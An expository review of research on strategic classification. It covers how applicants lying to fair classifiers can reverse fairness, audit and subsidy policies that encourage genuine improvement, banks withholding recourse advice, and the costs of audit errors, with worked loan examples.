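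Whether a reversal occurs depends on the dataset, the features and the training method. In the 2021 experiments, reversals were common on the Law School data when all its ordinal features were used, but rare on the COMPAS data about reoffending. Estornell and colleagues explain that the useful features in COMPAS contain less information about a person's race. The five datasets used in 2023 do not include COMPAS, so the later results may make reversals look somewhat more common than they are.

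The 2023 paper also considers agents who lie about their group, which the preprint had ruled out. Its theorems still assume a classifier that ignores group membership, but the authors point out that using group membership poses no new problem if agents can misreport it like any other feature. They tested this with EqOdds, which uses group membership, and measured the gap between agents' true groups. The reversals were even more dramatic, with a sudden change at a budget of 1, when agents could first lie about their group.

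### Actual budgets, and training with gaming in mind

The theorems guarantee a reversal at some budget, but that budget may be far from what real applicants have. In the general proof, the reversal occurs where the conventional classifier's gap is about to vanish, and by then that classifier may be accepting nearly everyone. In the last row of the table, the conventional rule has no gap but is right only 42% of the time. Few principals would keep such a rule, so a reversal there matters little. The reversal at 0.3 is more worrying because both rules still accept some people and reject others. The experiments suggest that moderate budgets can be enough to cause a reversal, but the lies are simulated, and nobody in these datasets was known to be gaming a classifier.

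Real classifiers also rarely meet the strict definition of selectivity, since a fair classifier usually accepts at least a few people whom the conventional one refuses. In the experiments, the authors therefore compare the number of people accepted only by the fair classifier with the number accepted only by the conventional one. Reversals are more common in the data when the fair classifier drops more people than it adds, but this is not a theorem.

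Lying costs both groups the same in this model, unlike in the work of Hu and colleagues, so a reversal can occur even when neither group finds it easier to lie. Unequal costs can make both classifiers less fair. If each point costs group B twice as much as group A in the example, a budget of 0.3 gives gaps of 0.61 for the conventional classifier and 0.63 for the fair one.

The most serious limit is that the fair classifiers were trained on data without gaming. A principal that expects gaming can allow for it. If people can add 0.1 to their scores, announcing a cut-off of 0.9 gives the intended effective cut-off of 0.8. If they can add 0.3, the highest possible effective cut-off is 0.7, because the scale ends at 1. To keep the gap at 0.32, the principal would then have to announce 0.5 and let in everyone with a true score of at least 0.2, which lowers accuracy to 58%. So a principal that knows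 the budget can avoid the reversal, but sometimes only with a large loss of accuracy. Estornell and colleagues left classifiers that anticipate gaming to future work.

*Partial Fairness Awareness*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Lv, Zheng and colleagues, describes several methods other researchers have since developed to address this problem. Some train classifiers that keep the cost of manipulation down for disadvantaged groups. Others, including one by Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian from 2024, use minimax group fairness, which minimises the highest error of any group. A classifier cannot improve on this measure just by treating the better-off group worse, which removes one reason for selectivity.

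Lv and colleagues propose hiding part of the rule. They argue that a public fairness constraint encourages reversals, while a secret one increases the number of qualified people who are rejected. Their principal publishes only a list of constraints it might be using, such as equal positive rates or no constraint. Agents start with a guess about which one applies, choose the report with the best expected result, and revise their beliefs after each decision. In experiments on real and synthetic data, this approach produced smaller gaps between groups and accepted a larger number of qualified people than either full disclosure or full secrecy.

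It is less clear that the method would keep working. Lv and colleagues prove that agents' beliefs converge on the true constraint, at which point the agents know what they would have known under full disclosure. Lv and colleagues also present fairness reversal as happening whenever agents game a fair classifier, and leave out the conditions on selectivity and budget. The agents in the 2023 paper respond to the classifier itself, so hiding the constraint would not help if they could still see who gets in.

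### Fairness without taking places away

Selective fairness also harms some people who tell the truth, because they lose a place that the conventional classifier would have given them. *Popularizing Fairness* (Estornell, Das, Juba and colleagues, 2023) addresses this harm. Under its definition, a person prefers the fair classifier if it gives them at least the same chance of acceptance as the conventional one. The fair classifier is γ-popular if at least a share γ of the population prefers it.

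Their example has six people, four qualified members of one group and two unqualified members of another. The classifiers accept people with certain probabilities.

| | Four qualified people | Two unqualified people | Gap | Accuracy | People no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.75 each | 0.25 each | 0.5 | 75% | |
| Fair, version 1 | 0.75 each | 0.55 each | 0.2 | 65% | 6 |
| Fair, version 2 | 1 for one, 2/3 for the others | 1 for one, 0.1 for the other | 0.2 | 65% | 2 |

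The two fair versions have the same gap and the same accuracy, but the first leaves nobody worse off and the second harms four of the six. A principal that looks only at accuracy and fairness has no reason to prefer the first.

Estornell and colleagues offer two ways to repair an existing fair classifier. One, direct outcome shift, makes the smallest change to people's chances that achieves both the required fairness and the required popularity. It can be computed efficiently because the algorithm can start with the people in each group who need the smallest increase, so it only has to try each way of dividing the required number between the two groups. It does not use anyone's true qualification, so it can equalise positive rates but not true or false positive rates. It also works when places are scarce.

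The other method, quantile lottery shift, sorts people into bands by score and runs a lottery in each band, with separate odds for each group. The principal learns the odds from past cases with known outcomes, so this method can handle all three rates. Finding the best odds is NP-hard if the number of bands can grow, but tractable if the number is fixed.

In their experiments on four datasets, fair classifiers that use randomness often had the support of less than half the population, while those that give a definite yes or no were mostly popular already. The authors report that their repairs achieved high popularity and fairness with little loss of accuracy. A drawback of protecting people's chances is that it also protects those the conventional classifier accepts by mistake.

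Estornell and colleagues did not test either repair against misreporting. Both repairs use group membership to decide about individuals, so they could give people a new reason to lie about their group. In the first example, requiring popularity would prevent a reversal only if the principal set the requirement close to 100%. Moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 takes places from 20% of the population, and everyone else counts as preferring the new rule, including those whom both rules refuse, so the selective classifier is already 80% popular. If the principal insisted that nobody lose a place, it would have to lower the cut-off to 0.2, and the fair rule would then stay fairer until both rules accepted everyone.

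In a doctoral dissertation completed under Vorobeychik in 2023, Estornell argues that pursuing only group fairness and accuracy can encourage gaming and leave many individuals worse off. Estornell proposes learning methods that protect individual welfare and, separately, an audit scheme meant to discourage gaming by making real improvement more attractive than lying.

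## Getting people to improve instead of lie, 2023 to 2026

Audits can make applicants honest, but an honest applicant with a low score still gets no loan. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of recourse, in which such applicants get accepted by actually improving, and examines how a decision maker should audit so that people choose recourse over lying.

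### Three options for a refused applicant

In their model, the principal publishes a fixed scoring rule, accepts every report that scores high enough, and can audit B reports on average. The rule is fixed because bank regulators typically expect a lender to apply one valid model consistently. An agent the rule would reject can improve at a cost, misreport, or do nothing. As in the 2021 model, an agent who misreports risks an audit and a fine c. No agent both improves and misreports, because either one is enough to be accepted.

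Suppose the loan is worth 1 and the principal audits each accepted report with probability q. Improving is worth 1 minus its cost, while a lie is worth 1 − (1 + c)q, as before. With a fine of c = 1 and q = 0.3, a lie is worth 0.4. An applicant who can qualify by spending 0.5 to pay off a debt will do so, while one who would have to spend 0.7 will lie. At q = 0.5, a lie is worth nothing, so both applicants improve.

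The best policy is again to audit all accepted reports with equal probability, for the same reason as in the 2021 paper. This policy is best for a principal that wants as many people as possible to prefer recourse to lying. It is also best for one that only wants profit, since the bank expects to lose money on successful liars and gain from applicants who improve. Neither principal needs to know anyone's cost of recourse.

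Estornell and colleagues prove this for any population, any recourse costs and any values that agents place on acceptance. Their proof uses the equilibrium with the most liars, and they show that a policy that is best in that equilibrium is also best in the others. The best policy may still leave many people lying if the budget is small.

### Spending part of the audit budget on subsidies

The principal can also make recourse cheaper, for example by paying for courses in financial literacy. Suppose that spending b multiplies everyone's recourse cost by s(b) and leaves B − b for audits. If all agents value acceptance equally, both kinds of principal should choose the b that maximises

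(B − b) / s(b).

An applicant prefers recourse to lying if the subsidised cost of recourse is below the expected loss from lying, which is proportional to B − b. The highest original cost at which an applicant still prefers recourse is therefore proportional to (B − b)/s(b).

Estornell and colleagues work through the case s(b) = 1/(b + 1), where the principal spends b of a budget B on subsidies and the rest on audits. The principal then maximises (B − b)(b + 1), which peaks at b = (B − 1)/2. With B = 9, the principal should spend 4 on subsidies and 5 on audits, which raises the quantity to 25, from 9 with no subsidies.

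Suppose there are 30 applicants, the fine is 1, and everyone either improves or lies. If the bank spends its whole budget of 9 on audits, each report has a 30% chance of being audited, and applicants improve if doing so costs them at most 0.6. If the bank spends 4 on subsidies and the other 5 on audits, the chance of an audit falls to about 17%, but improving costs applicants a fifth as much, so they improve if the unsubsidized cost is at most 1.67.

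The subsidy in this example is very effective because the first unit halves the cost of recourse for every applicant, however many there are. If each unit cut the original cost by only 5%, the bank should spend its whole budget on audits. In general, a subsidy is worthwhile only if spending some amount b of the budget B cuts recourse costs by at least the fraction b/B.

Estornell and colleagues prove in general that the two principals can disagree about subsidies when agents value acceptance differently. A made-up case with the same 30 applicants shows how. Some applicants, the savers, can qualify by building up savings at a cost of 0.1, but the loan is then worth only 0.6 to them instead of 1. The others, the debtors, can qualify at a cost of 0.8 and value the loan at 1 either way.

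| | Lying | Savers: improving | Debtors: improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9 on audits | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 on subsidies, 5 on audits | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Without subsidies, the savers improve and the debtors lie, and subsidies reverse this. A principal that wants as many people as possible to improve will favour the larger group, while one that seeks profit will favour the group that brings in more money.

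### What enforcement costs the applicants

Audits help the bank more than they help the people it audits. Suppose the bank would refuse 100 applicants, their recourse costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a loan is worth 1, and the fine is also 1. As in the earlier loan example, the bank expects to lose 0.2 on each liar who gets a loan and gain 0.4 on each applicant who improves.

| Audits | Liars | Total fines | Applicants' average gain | Bank's lending profit |
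|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | −20.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 | 0.82 | −6.4 |
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.63 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 8.0 | 0.52 | 29.6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 40.0 |

Total fines are highest when enforcement is moderate. More audits catch more liars at first, but eventually so few people lie that total fines fall. Estornell and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on total fines that rise and then fall in this way, and the same happens as the size of each fine increases.

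They also prove that the agents' average utility falls as audits or fines increase. Enforcement makes lying less attractive without improving the other two options, so no applicant can gain from it. They describe a profit-seeking principal's audits as benefiting the population as much as those of a principal that wants recourse. That is true if recourse is a social good in itself, as they assume, but measured by the applicants' own utility, both principals leave them worse off than if there were no audits. The comparison would change if the bank offered recourse only because audits protected it from liars.

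The authors simulated the model on four datasets: Adult, Law School, German Credit and Lending Club, which contains real loans. In the first two, all agents valued acceptance equally. In the two credit datasets, agents with less income and savings valued it more. Fines again peaked at middling enforcement, and agents' peak spending on recourse exceeded the peak amount they paid in fines. The principal's utility rose as more agents chose recourse, and the principal spent more on subsidies when subsidies cut costs more effectively. These results mainly confirm that the model behaves as the theorems predict. The datasets do not record what happens after a borrower pays off a debt, so the authors had to assume that changing a feature improves the person's qualification.

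### Why a bank may keep its advice to itself

The 2023 paper assumes that every refused applicant can find out how to qualify. Chen and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2025 paper, which has no audits. Their agents do not know the classifier and see only the profiles that accepted applicants share on sites such as GradCafe, a forum about graduate admissions. A liar copies whichever of these profiles is easiest to imitate.

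Advice from the bank is especially useful to liars because it describes someone who only just qualifies. Suppose a bank has a secret cut-off of 60, and the lowest accepted score posted so far is 75. Four refused applicants have scores of 55, 50, 45 and 42. Lying costs each of them 0.05 per point and a loan is worth 1, so none of them gains by copying the 75. The applicant with 55 can improve for only 0.02 per point, and will do so if the bank advises reaching 60, which gains the bank 0.4. But if that applicant posts the advice, the other three, who would need 0.10 per point to improve, will lie about having a score of 60, and the bank will lose 0.2 on each. If there is a 70% chance that the advice gets out, the expected loss is 0.42, which is more than the 0.4 gain, so the bank does better to give no advice.

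Chen and colleagues prove that choosing which advice to release is NP-hard. Different pieces of advice tempt some of the same people, so the bank cannot judge each piece separately.

Vorobeychik and his co-authors describe their work as the first to challenge the assumption that a profit-seeking system will offer recourse without outside intervention. However, Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, had already asked whether a decision-maker has a reason to offer it to everyone. According to their 2023 abstract, a decision-maker offers recourse to everyone only in extreme cases, such as when nobody can fake the recourse process. In the paper's current version, the best policy is to accept high scorers, offer recourse to those in the middle and refuse the rest. Olckers and Walsh cite Path to Apple Card, a programme that Apple offers to only some of the people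 it turns down for its credit card.

Refused applicants lose the most when a bank withholds advice. Chen and colleagues measure this loss as the extra effort needed to reach the nearest publicly known profile instead of the cut-off. In the example, the applicant with a score of 55 would have to gain 20 points instead of 5. The burden can also differ between groups. In Chen and colleagues' proof, which uses a single score, the gap in total effort arises only because one group has more refused members than the other.

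Their experiments used the Law School, Adult and German Credit data, with 100 runs on each, random costs for lying and improving, and a 70% chance that each profile became public. As the bank advised a larger share of refused applicants, fewer of them improved and more lied. The authors compared people by race, gender or age and report that withholding advice often hurts disadvantaged groups more. Results were similar when they changed the chance of a profile becoming public.

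A subsidy from a third party, such as a government, can change the bank's decision. If it covers 60% of the cost of improving, the three liars in the example would pay 0.04 per point to improve and 0.05 to lie. The bank could then advise all four applicants and gain 1.6. With a 40% subsidy, all three would still lie.

In the experiments, nearly everyone improved as the subsidy approached the full cost. Small subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups because they helped only people who could already improve at low cost, and who were mostly from the advantaged group. The main text describes subsidies of up to 0.4 as strong, but under the paper's definition, and in its appendix, larger numbers mean larger subsidies. The theorems on subsidies hold the released advice fixed, so they do not show how much more advice a bank would release. The paper does not establish whether the benefits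 would justify the expense.

### Audits that accuse honest people

Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies to audits partly because audits are sometimes wrong, so a system that relies on large fines will sometimes impose them on people who told the truth. The 2023 model assumes that audits are reliable, which rules this out. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for mistakes and design the scoring rule and the audits together.

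In their main example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can either improve or fake their income, but they can only earn the credential and can only fake the asset figure. Acceptance is worth 1 and the fine is 1, so a liar who gets caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. The table shows what each route to acceptance costs an applicant, including the expected loss from audits.

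| | 5% chance of detection | 40% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |

The same applicant fakes assets under light auditing and earns the credential under heavy auditing. The lender could manage with less than 40%, because it only has to make lying cost more than the credential. That takes a 20% chance of detection for assets and 15% for income. Deterring an applicant who has no honest way to qualify takes at least twice as high a chance, so recourse reduces the amount of auditing the lender needs.

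The scoring rule affects the audit problem only through how much applicants save by faking. If the lender doubled the weight on assets, a lie half as large would close the same shortfall and cost 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the lender would have to raise the chance of detection from 20% to 25%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore split the design into two steps. The lender finds the best audits for each possible scoring rule, then picks the rule with the best overall result.

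They study auditing mistakes in a simpler case, where unqualified people cannot improve. Suppose there are 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants, faking costs 0.2, and an audit system that catches liars with probability p also flags honest people with probability 0.1p. Just below p = 0.4, all the unqualified applicants lie, and about 300 get through. At 0.4 they stop lying, and the lender wrongly flags 20 honest applicants. At 0.8 it wrongly flags 40 and deters no one else. Accuracy and welfare both peak at the lowest p that deters lying, unless mistakes are so common that auditing is not worthwhile at all. If the expected loss from false accusations grows large enough, honest people stop applying.

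The peak is this sharp because all the liars in the example face the same temptation. In a simulation with more varied applicants, accuracy and welfare still peaked. But the lender preferred more auditing than was best for welfare, because it does not bear the harm of false accusations.

The lender and the public also disagree about how to deter people from lying. A liar cares only about the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught, so a 40% chance of losing 2 deters as well as a 10% chance of losing 8. The lender prefers the second option because it needs fewer checks and flags 5 honest applicants instead of 20. But each of those 5 loses four times as much, and if harm grows with the square of the loss, as in one of the paper's cases, the total harm to honest applicants is four times as high. A planner who counts this harm would choose lighter penalties and more checks. When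 harm grows this way, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how tempting the lie is, so the planner would respond to a stronger temptation with more checks and the same penalty.

This answers part of the objection from Chen and colleagues, since a principal can limit the harm by auditing no more than necessary and keeping fines moderate. Some honest people would still pay fines, and the model includes no appeals. Recourse also becomes less attractive when an audit can wrongly flag someone who has improved.

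### Improvement under fair rules

A principal that also wants to be fair between groups can change who improves. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies a firm that sets a separate cut-off for each group and does not audit. Agents can improve, game the score or do nothing. Improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score further, and it always makes the agent qualified. When improving doesn't take too much effort, agents just below the cut-off game the score, because a small boost is enough, and those further below improve.

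The simulations use scores from 0 to 1. Gaming reduces an applicant's payoff by 0.2 and raises the score by between 0.07 and 0.45, while improving reduces the payoff by 0.3 and raises the score by at least 0.45. If the cut-off is 0.6, an unqualified applicant with a score of 0.45 will improve, because gaming might not add the 0.15 needed. If the firm lowers the cut-off to 0.5, the same applicant will game the score, because gaming is certain to add the 0.05 needed.

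Fairness rules often reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under several conditions on scores and cut-offs, that lowering that group's cut-off reduces improvement among its members, and that raising the other group's cut-off increases improvement in that other group. The lesson from fairness reversals was that an inclusive classifier is less likely to become the unfair one when people lie, but such a classifier may also give the disadvantaged group less reason to improve.

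A firm that expects people to respond can avoid much of the damage. Without fairness rules, it sets higher cut-offs than a firm that ignores gaming, which leads more unqualified people to improve but also pushes more qualified people into gaming. In simulations based on American credit scores, fairness rules reduced improvement among African American applicants when the firm ignored gaming. When the firm anticipated gaming, it lowered their cut-off only slightly to equalise acceptance rates, and more of them improved.

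The simulations probably exaggerate how much people can gain by improving. The authors cite evidence that real steps such as repaying on time add about 45 to 85 points to a credit score. That is 8% to 15% of the usual FICO range of 300 to 850, but the simulated boost for unqualified people is 45% to 85% of the range. With smaller boosts, many people far below the cut-off would have no reason to try to improve.

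Audits could also reduce the conflict between fairness and improvement. At the lower cut-off of 0.5, gaming is worth 0.8 to the applicant with a score of 0.45, and improving is worth 0.7. If audits could expose the gaming and the fine were 1, a detection chance just above 5% would be enough to make this applicant improve.
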